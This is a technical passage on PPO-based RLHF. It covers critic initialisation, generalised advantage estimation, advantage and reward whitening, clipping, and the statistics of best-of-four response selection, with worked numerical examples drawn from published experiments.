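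A low baseline would do no harm on average if each advantage were the actual reward minus the critic's prediction. PPO usually computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which has a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$, the advantage equals that difference. At lower values, GAE replaces part of the actual reward with the critic's predictions for the text after the token, and a score that arrives $n$ tokens later has a weight of $\lambda^n$. With the common setting of 0.95, a score 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.6%, so the advantage depends almost entirely on the critic.

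Suppose an actor can either finish its answer now or reason for another 500 tokens, and both choices would earn a score of 1. If the critic copied from the reward model predicts 0.2 throughout the next stretch of unfinished reasoning, GAE estimates a return of 1 for finishing and about 0.2 for continuing. PPO then makes finishing more likely, although the two choices are equally good. These errors don't average out, and they would shorten responses in the way Yuan and colleagues observed.

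The proposed remedy, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), has two parts. The first, value pretraining, keeps the actor fixed, usually at the SFT model, and trains the critic on actual final rewards ($\lambda=1$) until its error settles. This is a longer form of critic warm-up, and developers can save the trained critic and reuse it in later runs. The second part uses different values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the actor during PPO. The critic continues to train on actual rewards, while the actor's advantages still use $\lambda=0.95$, which makes its updates less noisy.

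They tested the method on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. An automatic checker gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and there was no KL penalty. With responses limited to a context of about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was:

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| Value pretraining without separate λ settings | 29.4% |
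| GRPO, which has no critic | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

At 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored about 49% and GRPO scored 38.9%. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, is larger because it compares ordinary PPO at 8,000 tokens with VC-PPO at 16,000.

It is uncertain how much of the gain comes from value pretraining alone. The run that scored 29.4% has the same results on three of four measures as a run in which the actor's $\lambda$ was 1, so it probably differed from ordinary PPO in the actor's $\lambda$ as well as in pretraining. Yuan and colleagues also report no run that combines separate $\lambda$ settings with an unpretrained critic. Response length is better evidence for pretraining, because it stopped collapsing once the critic matched the initial actor.

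Yuan and colleagues also varied how long they pretrained the critic. AIME accuracy was 20.6% after 50 steps, 30.1% after 100 and 25.1% after 150. They suspect overfitting at 150 steps, but the other measures hardly changed between 100 and 150, so the evidence for stopping at 100 is weak, and the gain from 50 to 100 is more informative. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They argue that the quick phase only brings the predictions into the right range, while the critic learns which tokens help during the slow phase. If they are right, a brief warm-up may end before the more useful learning starts.

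Ordinary RLHF is easier for a copied critic, because chat responses are usually much shorter than these chains of reasoning and the score the critic has to predict comes from the model it was copied from, instead of an automatic checker. The choice of $\lambda$ can also make a large difference. Cai and colleagues used 0.99 because it led to higher rewards. At that setting, a score 300 tokens away keeps 5% of its weight, compared with about 0.00002% at 0.95.

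### Training a reward model to predict at every token

Instead of correcting the critic after copying it, Nikulkov changed how the reward model is trained. His method, temporally coherent reward modelling, keeps the usual loss on pairs of complete responses and adds two terms for each response of $T$ tokens:

$$0.01\sum_{t<T}\big(r_t-\bar r_T\big)^2+0.1\sum_{t<T}\big(r_t-\bar r_{t+1}\big)^2$$

In this formula, $r_t$ is the model's output after token $t$, and $r_T$ is the final score. A bar marks a number that the program treats as a constant. The first term pulls every earlier output towards the final score. Because each output is computed without the rest of the response, the best output is the average final score of responses that begin the same way, which is what a critic should predict. The second term pulls each output towards the next one, which smooths the predictions. The two terms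 are close to the two standard ways of training a critic, on the final outcome and on its own next prediction.

The first term treats the final score as a constant to keep the earlier outputs from distorting it. Nikulkov writes that final accuracy falls faster without this, but most of the figures in his tables show the opposite. At the strength he chose, the difference is 0.1 percentage points. The strength matters far more. Making the first term 100 times as strong, and using it alone, cut final accuracy from 92.6% to 72.8%.

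With the chosen strengths, the model became much better at judging half-finished responses and stayed about as accurate on complete ones:

| Base model | Complete responses: ordinary / coherent | First half only: ordinary / coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% / 84.2% | 48.0% / 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% / 90.4% | 52.0% / 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% / 92.5% | 51.1% / 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% / 93.6% | 60.1% / 88.9% |

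The first half of a response is therefore often enough to tell which response is better, but the outputs of ordinary reward models do not reflect this. In Nikulkov's example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 in place of 8. The ordinary model's outputs jump around throughout, while the coherent model's output drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers over the correct numbers that follow.

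He then used the coherent reward model as the critic in PPO with Llama 3.1 8B. In one version, the critic started as a copy of the reward model and was trained as usual. In another, he trained only a small set of added weights. In the third, he froze the critic, so one model served as both reward model and critic. All three performed about as well as ordinary PPO when a separate reward model scored their responses, and the frozen version also used less memory and time.

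Gemini 3 Pro compared the version with added weights against ordinary PPO on 1,000 prompts. It preferred the new version on 33.7% and ordinary PPO on 34.3%, and the rest were ties or depended on the order of the responses. These results are still consistent with a gap of about five percentage points in either direction. The comparison left out the frozen critic, and the only evidence of quality for that version is the reward model's score. A better-prepared critic reduced the resources needed for training in this experiment, but there is no sign that it improved the responses.

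One of Nikulkov's results seems to contradict the advice to warm up the critic. An ordinary copied critic needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, so he froze the actor for the first 25. The actor ended up worse than actors trained from the start, and he concludes that freezing it wasted the data from those steps.

His setting of $\lambda$ is another possible explanation. He used $\lambda=1$, at which a critic's errors add noise but do not push the actor in a wrong direction on average. Warm-up then has less to prevent, and its benefit may not make up for the steps lost to it. At $\lambda=0.95$, the critic's errors can push the actor in a wrong direction, so warm-up has more to prevent. The same reasoning may explain why a frozen critic still worked as the actor changed in his experiments.

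### Choosing a starting point

Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model is a sensible default in RLHF when the reward model has learned from many comparisons, responses are fairly short and $\lambda$ is close to 1. It requires nothing extra, and the InternLM2 experiment suggests that it can help the critic for much of a run. The benefit shrinks if developers train the critic long enough before they start updating the actor, because a critic started from the SFT model can then catch up.

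Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model is a disadvantage when responses run to thousands of tokens, $\lambda$ is well below 1 and the actor starts training at once. If an automatic checker supplies the rewards, there may be no suitable reward model to copy, and developers can start the critic from the actor's initial weights with a new head. In either case, the critic's explained variance is a more reliable guide to when to unfreeze the actor than a fixed number of steps.

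When PPO trains only on the best of four responses, developers have to choose which responses to use for the critic's warm-up, because a critic trained only on selected responses learns to predict their higher scores.

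## From reward to weight update

Once the critic makes usable predictions, PPO can use the score of a finished response to update the actor's weights. It first calculates an advantage for every token in the batch, then updates the weights, often several times, while keeping those advantages fixed.

### Storing the old log-probabilities

After the actor has generated a batch and the reward model has scored it, the program stores three numbers for each token: the token's log-probability under the actor, its log-probability under the reference model, and the critic's prediction from just before the token. The actor's log-probability is called the old log-probability because the actor's weights are about to change.

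Comparing a token's old log-probability with the reference model's gives the token's KL penalty, and comparing it later with the updated actor's shows how far the token's probability has moved. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham and colleagues, 2025) calculates the penalty from the old policy, so the token rewards do not change while the actor trains on the batch.

Both comparisons require the same weights to give the same probability every time. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, breaks this condition. Hugging Face disabled it in its summarisation study because it makes the KL penalties unreliable and the actor appear to have changed before its weights are updated.

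### Generalised advantage estimation

Take the three-token response from the discussion of the KL penalty, with token rewards of −0.02, −0.01 and 0.97. Suppose the critic predicted 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 before the three tokens. GAE starts with the change in outlook that each token brings:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

$V_t$ is the critic's prediction of the remaining reward before token $t$. It is zero after the last token because no reward remains. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but RLHF programs usually set it to 1. Before the first token, the critic predicted 0.4. The actor then received −0.02 for that token, and the critic predicted another 0.5, so $\delta_1=-0.02+0.5-0.4=0.08$.

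The advantage adds up these changes from token $t$ onwards and gives later ones less weight:

$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

A program can use the second form to compute the advantages from last to first. With $\lambda=0.95$, the last advantage is 0.27, the middle one is $0.19+0.95\times0.27\approx0.447$, and the first is $0.08+0.95\times0.447\approx0.504$.

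| Token | Reward | Critic's prediction | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.504 | 0.54 |
| 2 | −0.01 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.447 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

At $\lambda=0$, the advantage is $\delta_t$. At $\lambda=1$, the later predictions cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The first advantage is then the actual reward from that point on, 0.94, minus the prediction of 0.4.

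This cancellation determines how much a wrong prediction can distort an advantage. Suppose the critic had predicted 0.9 instead of 0.5 before the second token. At $\lambda=0$, the first token's advantage would rise from 0.08 to 0.48, although neither the token nor the final score had changed. At $\lambda=0.95$ it would rise only from 0.504 to 0.524, and at $\lambda=1$ it would stay at 0.54. But a high $\lambda$ makes the advantages noisier, because each one then includes all the randomness in the rest of the response.

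### Whitening the advantages

Most programs then whiten the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. All five implementations that Ivison and colleagues compared do this. The three advantages at $\lambda=0.95$ have a mean of 0.407 and a standard deviation of 0.0996, so whitening turns them into +0.98, +0.40 and −1.37.

The last token's advantage is now negative, even though the response did better than the critic predicted at every point. Real batches contain thousands of tokens, and subtracting their mean works almost like subtracting a constant baseline, which leaves the average update unchanged. But a token can still become less likely just because other tokens in the batch had larger advantages, so the choice of responses for the batch can change the sign of a token's advantage.

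Dividing by the standard deviation keeps update sizes steady when the reward scale changes, but it also amplifies noise when the responses are about equally good. If the advantages in a batch have a standard deviation of only 0.01, whitening multiplies their differences by about 100, whether those differences reflect quality or chance. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's original code whitens each minibatch separately, so the mean and standard deviation are noisier when minibatches are small.

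### The probability ratio and clipping

The actor's update depends on how much more likely each token has become since generation:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

PPO changes the actor's weights to increase the clipped objective, which Ye and colleagues give in its standard form:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

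The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting $\epsilon=0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. For one token with an advantage of +0.5 and another with −0.5, the objective behaves like this:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Raises the probability |
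| +0.5 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| +0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Raises the probability |
| −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | Lowers the probability |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 | None |
| −0.5 | 1.3 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.65 | Lowers the probability |

If the old probability was 10%, the token with the positive advantage stops contributing a gradient once its probability rises above 12%, and the token with the negative advantage stops once its probability falls below 8%. In both cases the minimum is then constant, so small changes to the weights don't affect it. If a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient remains, so later steps can correct it.

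The limits are relative to the old probability, so they allow rare tokens only tiny absolute changes. A token at 0.1% reaches the upper limit at 0.12%. A token above about 83% cannot reach it, because its probability cannot exceed 100%.

Clipping removes a token's own gradient, but updates for other tokens can still move its probability further because all tokens share the actor's weights. Hugging Face compared two versions of the Adam optimiser and recorded ratios between 0.74 and 1.23 with the TensorFlow version early in training, and between 0.40 and 1.81 with the more aggressive PyTorch version. The share of clipped ratios rose from about 0.5% to 2.0%.

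On the first gradient step after generation, every ratio equals one. The gradient of the ratio then equals the gradient of the log-probability, so PPO makes the same update as the ordinary policy gradient. Clipping can affect the update only from the second step on the same batch.

### The critic's update

The critic trains on the same responses, usually by minimizing the squared error between its predictions and the total rewards that followed. In the example, the critic predicted 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and the rewards from each point to the end of the response totaled 0.94, 0.96 and 0.97, so the squared errors are 0.292, 0.212 and 0.073.

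Some programs instead set the critic's target to the unwhitened advantage plus the old prediction. At $\lambda=0.95$ the targets are 0.904, 0.947 and 0.97, which depend partly on the critic's own predictions. At $\lambda=1$ the two kinds of target are identical, so VC-PPO, which uses a separate $\lambda$ of 1 for the critic, in effect trains it on actual rewards.

Many programs also clip the critic's loss. A common version is

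$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big((V_t-G_t)^2,\,(V_t^{\text{clip}}-G_t)^2\big)\Big],\qquad V_t^{\text{clip}}=V_t^{\text{old}}+\mathrm{clip}(V_t-V_t^{\text{old}},\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon)$$

where $G_t$ is the target. Suppose the old prediction was 0.4, the target is 0.94 and training has raised the prediction to 0.65. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the clipped prediction is 0.6. Its squared error of 0.116 is larger than the unclipped 0.084, so the maximum is a constant and the gradient is zero. If the prediction had fallen to 0.1 instead, the unclipped error would be larger and the gradient would still push it upwards.

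The critic's clip range is in points of reward, while the actor's is a ratio. Ivison and colleagues and Hugging Face's summarisation study both set the critic's range to 0.2. Because reward models score on different scales, that value can be loose with one and very tight with another. If a critic predicts −1 where the actual reward is 4.5, and each batch moves the prediction by at most 0.2, it needs about 28 batches to reach 4.5.

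### Scaling the rewards

Developers can rescale rewards at two points. Normalisation applies a fixed shift and scale to the reward model's scores before PPO begins. Reward whitening rescales the token rewards, which include the KL penalties, during PPO, and recalculates the scale for every batch or minibatch.

OpenAI's version of reward whitening subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and then adds the mean back. This has a side effect because nearly all token rewards are close to zero and only the last one is large. In a batch of identical 50-token responses that each score 4.5, ignoring the KL penalty, the mean token reward is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.63. After whitening, the last token's reward is 7.09 and every earlier token's is about −0.05. The actor is now penalised slightly for each token it adds, although the reward model never penalised length. When scores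 are negative on average, the sign reverses and each additional token receives a small positive reward.

This probably explains part of what Hugging Face found when it trained summarisation models with and without reward whitening. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, which the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred less often. When the summaries were of similar length, the two sets of models performed about equally.

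Advantage whitening helps explain why Ivison and colleagues could leave their rewards unscaled. If a reward model's scores and $\beta$ both double, every advantage doubles, and whitening removes the difference. If only the scores double, the updates stay about the same size, but the KL penalty has half as much influence on them.

### Passes per batch

Generating responses is slow, which is a reason to train on each batch several times. Ivison and colleagues found that generation took more than 95% of PPO's training time. In the usual loop, the program shuffles the batch at the start of each pass, divides it into minibatches, and updates the weights once per minibatch. Four passes over a batch with two minibatches therefore produce eight updates from one round of generation. Every update after the first trains the actor on responses from an older version of itself.

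Ivison and colleagues found that several passes per batch destabilised training, though they give no figures. They used one pass and put the whole batch of 64 responses into a single minibatch, so each batch gives only one gradient step. With the standard ratio to the old policy, their default setup therefore never clips anything.

They also tried generating 512 responses at once and training on them in eight minibatches. At first, the program calculated all log-probabilities and critic predictions before the eight updates, as most implementations do. Training became severely unstable, and they traced this to the critic, whose loss did not fall fast enough to supply reliable advantages. Recalculating the log-probabilities and predictions before each minibatch solved the problem. If the program also uses the new log-probabilities as the old policy's, every ratio starts each minibatch at one,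 so clipping no longer limits the total change over the eight updates.

With that fix, the larger batch cut training time from 60 hours to 12, while average benchmark performance fell from 61.7% to 61.1%. Training with batches of 256 prompts with four responses each took 32 hours and reached 61.4%.

Several passes over each batch can still work. Hugging Face made four passes over batches of 512 and went through its set of prompts about eight and a half times. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from Hugging Face's best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. In two runs, 1-billion-parameter models drifted very far from the reference model and produced poor summaries, but larger models trained with the same settings improved as expected.

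Batch size and response length may explain the difference. Hugging Face's batches had eight times as many scored responses, so a few unusually high or low scores affected each gradient less. Its summaries were at most 53 tokens long, whereas Ivison and colleagues allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens, which makes the critic's task harder. Neither team varied these factors separately, so a developer who wants more than one pass should watch the critic's loss and the share of clipped ratios.

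### Responses without an end token

Developers often give a fixed low reward to a response that reaches the length limit without an end token. The right value depends on the scores finished responses receive.

In Hugging Face's summarisation study, this fixed reward was −1. In one of the study's examples, the SFT model's finished summary scored −3.4 and the human-written one −1.7, so the actor would have received a higher reward for running into the length limit than for finishing either summary. Such cases become rarer as training raises the scores, but the fixed reward works reliably only if it is below nearly all ordinary scores.

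The −10 that Ivison and colleagues used is safer in this respect but can distort whitening. Suppose one token in 64 has an advantage 10 points below the mean of the others, which have a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation is then about 1.6, so whitening shrinks the other advantages by more than a third. The distortion can be worse in practice, because unfinished responses contain the most tokens.

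Some of these problems begin in SFT. Programs pad the responses in a batch to the same length, often with the end token. The SFT loss excludes padding, so it also excludes the real end tokens, and the model never learns to stop. Hugging Face used a separate padding token, and its final models learned to end their summaries.

### The case against clipping and token-level credit

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF can do without many of these PPO components. PPO was designed for actors that start with random weights, where a few bad updates can ruin training. An RLHF actor starts as a competent language model that already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. In one of the paper's SFT models, after the first token of a response, the most likely next token typically had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 together had more than 90%, out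 of a vocabulary of 32,000. The paper concludes that updates are stable enough to use the full, noisy reward, and that reducing the noise is not worth biasing the advantages.

They tested this by training Llama 7B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased from 1. Keeping $\lambda$ at 1, they then removed clipping from both the actor and the critic, and finally the probability ratio. Neither change hurt the reward, and removing clipping may have helped slightly. Across all their models and datasets, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average.

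These runs took only two gradient steps per batch, and no ratio could be clipped in the first step. They are good evidence that clipping is unnecessary when a program makes one or two small updates before generating new responses, but they provide little evidence about four passes over several minibatches, where the actor can move further from the old policy.

Their other claim is that PPO need not treat each token as a separate action. REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, can treat the whole response as one action, and their version subtracts a moving average of past rewards instead of a critic's prediction. They compared it with PPO and with what they call vanilla policy gradient, which has a critic and token-level advantages but sets $\lambda=1$ and drops clipping and the ratio. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those in the dataset, and the models won this often:

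| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with a moving average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |

Most of the improvement comes between the first two rows, which both use a critic and token-level advantages. The gains there are 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 percentage points, while replacing the critic and treating the response as one action adds only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0. Removing clipping and the ratio made little difference in the separate tests, so $\lambda$ is the most likely cause of the large gap. The Llama model trained with PPO also averaged only 16.5 tokens per response, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient. Critic errors can shorten responses in this way when $\lambda$ is below 1.

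The gap between the last two rows is small because, with freshly sampled responses, the two methods give the same update on average. At $\lambda=1$, a token's advantage is the remaining reward minus a baseline. REINFORCE subtracts a baseline from the total reward, which differs from the remaining reward only by the KL penalties on earlier tokens. In the three-token example, a constant baseline of 0.4 would give every token an advantage of 0.54, while the critic gives 0.54, 0.46 and 0.27. The critic can only make the update less noisy, and in these experiments it did not reduce the noise enough to beat a moving average.

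Some evidence suggests that Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO was weaker than it could have been. On both dialogue tests it lost heavily to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on human comparisons without a reward model or new responses. Ivison and colleagues also trained on this dialogue data, with $\lambda=0.95$ and a critic copied from the reward model, and their PPO and DPO scored almost the same across their benchmarks, at 57.9% and 57.8%. Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO reached 67.6% on summarisation, while Hugging Face's result was nearly 80% with the same dataset and the same size of Pythia model. These comparisons are only suggestive, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may judge differently and Hugging Face trained on about three times as many responses.

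### When a well-trained critic helps

VC-PPO, the value-calibrated method of Yuan and colleagues, later provided evidence for keeping the critic by beating the critic-free GRPO on competition mathematics. Ordinary PPO collapsed in the same experiments, which supports Ahmadian and colleagues' diagnosis that a poor critic combined with a low $\lambda$ does serious damage. Ahmadian and colleagues' remedy is to remove the critic, whereas Yuan and colleagues train it before the actor starts to learn.

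Conditions in the mathematics experiments were more favourable to a critic. The responses were far longer than the dialogues, many of which ended within 60 tokens, so there was more random variation for a critic to remove. An automatic checker supplied the reward and there was no KL penalty, so the critic had a single, stable target to predict: whether the solution would be correct. Yuan and colleagues also compared their critic with a baseline calculated from a group of responses, rather than with a moving average over all prompts.

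The case for a better critic remains weak in RLHF with shorter responses, since Nikulkov's carefully prepared critics did not improve the responses. For a chat model, it therefore makes sense to try raising $\lambda$ towards 1 first, which takes less compute than training the critic for a long time.

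## How best-of-four selection changes the responses

PPO's advantages depend on which responses are in the batch, and best-of-four selection changes the batch before PPO calculates them.

### Four responses and one winner

Suppose the current actor generates four independent responses to a prompt, and they score 0.2, 0.9, 1.4 and −0.3. The program keeps only the third response. The four scores average 0.55, so the selected response is 0.85 points above the average, even though the actor's weights haven't changed.

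The program makes this choice separately for each prompt. Lambert also describes keeping the highest-scoring responses in the whole batch. In his example of five prompts with four responses each, choosing the best response to each prompt gives scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Choosing the best five overall keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, which raises the average score from 0.76 to 0.78. But comparing scores across prompts is questionable, because the reward model's loss compares only responses to the same prompt. A score of 0.7 can therefore indicate different levels of quality on different prompts.

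Developers also have to decide whether to include the KL penalty when ranking responses. Zhang and colleagues rank them by the reward model's score alone. Including the penalty can change which response ranks first. With $\beta=0.05$, a response that scores 1.4 and has a log ratio of 14 to the reference model falls to 0.7 after the penalty, while one that scores 0.9 with a log ratio of 2 falls to 0.8.

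Exact ties are rare with a learned reward model unless the actor generates the same response more than once. They are common when an automatic checker gives only 0 or 1. Most programs take the first of the tied responses, which is as fair as a random choice if the responses are still in the order the actor generated them. Lambert suggests sorting responses by length before scoring to reduce computation on padding. A program that does this and doesn't restore the original order could favour the shortest response in every tie.

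If all four responses are identical, selection has no effect and the three extra generations are wasted. Selection also gains little when the responses are nearly identical. With scores of 1.40, 1.41, 1.39 and 1.40, the best response is only 0.01 points above the average, and it may differ from the others only in its punctuation.

### The distribution of selected responses

Let $F(y)$ be the share of the actor's responses to a prompt that score below response $y$, and assume that scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur. Response $y$ wins if it appears in one of the four positions and the other three responses all score lower. There are four positions, and the other three score lower with probability $F(y)^3$, so

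$$\pi^{(4)}(y\mid x)=4\,F(y)^3\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The cumulative distribution gives the same result, because all four responses score below a given level with probability $F^4$, and the derivative of $F^4$ with respect to $F$ is $4F^3$.

A response at the median has $F=0.5$, so selection halves its probability. A response has to score higher than 63% of the actor's output ($F=0.63$) before selection makes it more likely. Even the best response becomes at most four times as likely.

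| Rank among the actor's responses | Share before selection | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 25% | 0.4% |
| Second quarter | 25% | 5.9% |
| Third quarter | 25% | 25.4% |
| Top quarter | 25% | 68.4% |

Best-of-four selection removes poor responses more reliably than it finds exceptional ones. If only 1% of the actor's responses contain a particular good idea, at least one of four responses will contain it about 3.9% of the time.

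The selected response has a 4/5 probability of scoring higher on the reward model than a fresh response from the same actor. Each of the five responses, the original four and the fresh one, is equally likely to score highest, and the selected response scores higher than the fresh one whenever the best of the five is among the original four. People may not agree with the reward model's scores.

Selection depends only on the order of the scores. If the winning score in the example were 14 instead of 1.4, the same response would win. The optimum of PPO's objective, by contrast, depends on the size of the scores because it multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. In winner-only PPO, the size still matters after selection because the score is part of the selected response's reward.

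### Gain, drift and diminishing returns

The expected score of the selected response is known as max@4. How far it exceeds the average score depends on how much the scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution, the gain is a fixed number of standard deviations:

| Responses per prompt | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Chance of beating a fresh response | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
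| 2 | 0.56 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 89% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% | 1.84 |

The gain from best-of-four depends on the standard deviation of scores among responses to the same prompt, because all four candidates answer the same prompt. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 across a whole dataset but only 0.5 within each prompt, best-of-four gains about 0.5 points.

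Selection also changes any other property correlated with the score. If length has a correlation of 0.3 with the score and a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the selected responses will be about $1.03\times0.3\times100\approx31$ tokens longer on average, assuming length and score are normally distributed.

The last column shows how far the distribution of selected responses lies from the actor's own. A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. For four responses, the log ratio is $\log(4F^3)=\log4+3\log F$. Among selected responses, $\log F$ averages $-1/4$, so the divergence is $\log4-3/4\approx0.64$. The same calculation for $n$ responses gives

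$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-four selection raises the reward with little more drift than necessary. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, weighting responses by $\exp(r/\beta)$ raises the average score by $1/\beta$ and produces a divergence of $1/(2\beta^2)$, the smallest possible for that gain. Best-of-four raises the average by 1.03, which requires a divergence of at least 0.53 nats, and it produces 0.64.

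In winner-only PPO, this divergence is measured from the current actor. Once the actor has drifted from the reference model, its divergence from that model and the divergence caused by selection don't simply add up. Repeated selection can therefore move the actor much further than the table shows. If the actor learned to reproduce the distribution of its selected responses exactly, choosing the best of four again would be equivalent to choosing the best of 16 from the original actor, because $(F^4)^4=F^{16}$. PPO doesn't reproduce that distribution exactly, so the calculation only illustrates how selection can compound.

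Within one round, each additional response soon adds much less. A new response helps only if it scores higher than all the earlier ones, which happens half the time for the second response, a quarter of the time for the fourth and one time in 16 for the sixteenth. The third and fourth responses raise the expected best score by an average of about 0.23 standard deviations each, and the next four raise it by about 0.10 each.

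Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. By the formula, the divergence was only about 8.4 nats. If the scores were normally distributed, the expected gain would be about 3.9 standard deviations, less than four times the gain from four responses. Generating and scoring the responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours.

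In actual training, generating more responses can stop helping much sooner. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) varied the number of responses per prompt when training a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with GRPO. They kept a subset with widely spread rewards rather than only the best response. For a given amount of training time, about 64 responses worked best, and performance fell beyond 128 because generation slowed and the extra responses added little variety.

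Generating four responses need not take four times as long as generating one, since a GPU can generate many at once. In Xu and colleagues' timing test, the time per generated token fell 21-fold as the number of responses per GPU rose from 8 to 512. When updating the weights, however, the GPUs ran out of memory with more than 32 responses each. Training on only the best of four responses can therefore save memory during the update, even if it saves little time.

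Another approach is to generate responses until one passes a threshold. If 40% of responses pass, this takes 2.5 attempts on average, and the accepted response beats a fresh one 80% of the time, as with best-of-four. The divergence is $\log(1/0.4)\approx0.92$ nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-four, so this approach generates fewer responses on average but causes more drift. The developer also has to find a threshold that suits every prompt.

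### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Coste and colleagues give the KL formula as an exact result, as many other papers do. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. The formula assumes that the actor never produces the same response twice. When repeats are possible, the probability of selecting response $y$ is

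$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F_{\le}(y)^n-F_{<}(y)^n$$

where $F_{\le}$ is the share of responses that score no higher than $y$, and $F_{<}$ is the share that score strictly lower.

For example, the actor that named Australia's capital answered "Canberra" 70% of the time and the lower-scoring "Sydney" 30% of the time. The best of four is "Sydney" only if all four responses are, so selection raises the share of "Canberra" to $1-0.3^4=99.2\%$. The probability of "Canberra" cannot quadruple from 70%, so the divergence is only 0.32 nats, half of what the formula gives. With more responses, the divergence approaches $\log(1/0.7)\approx0.36$, while the formula's value keeps growing.

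Repeats also lower the win rate. In this example, all four answers are the same about a quarter of the time, and selection then does nothing. If a tie counts as half a win, the selected answer beats a fresh one 65% of the time, instead of the 80% given by $n/(n+1)$. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is also an upper bound.

The formula's error is negligible when responses are long and varied. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is $24\delta$ for four responses. If the most likely response has a probability of 0.001, the error is at most 0.024 nats. Beirami and colleagues tested the formula with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that it noticeably overstated the divergence on prompts with predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

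### Temperature and variety

The sampling temperature controls how much the four responses differ. At a temperature near zero, the actor nearly always picks its most likely token, so the four responses are almost identical. A higher temperature spreads the scores out, which gives selection more to work with, but it also produces more mistakes and eventually lowers the average. The following numbers are invented to show the trade-off:

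| Temperature | Average score | Standard deviation | Expected best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.52 |
| 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.13 |

The best temperature for best-of-four selection is often higher than the best one for ordinary use, where the user sees a single response. Here, 0.7 is best for ordinary use, but best-of-four works better at 1.0.

Developers can choose any temperature at deployment, but in PPO the program must compute log-probabilities at the same temperature it used for sampling. Top-p sampling, which Lambert lists among the settings to tune, can cause a similar mismatch. It keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%, and rescales those probabilities. If the program then computes log-probabilities over the full vocabulary, it understates how likely each sampled token was.

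Selection can also become less useful during training. As PPO concentrates the actor's probability on fewer responses, the scores for each prompt usually move closer together, and the best of four moves closer to the average. Developers can monitor this by logging the standard deviation of the four scores. Raising the sampling temperature restores some variety, but four similar scores may also mean that the prompt is too easy or that the reward model gives similar scores to responses that differ in quality.

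### Published recipes with selection inside PPO

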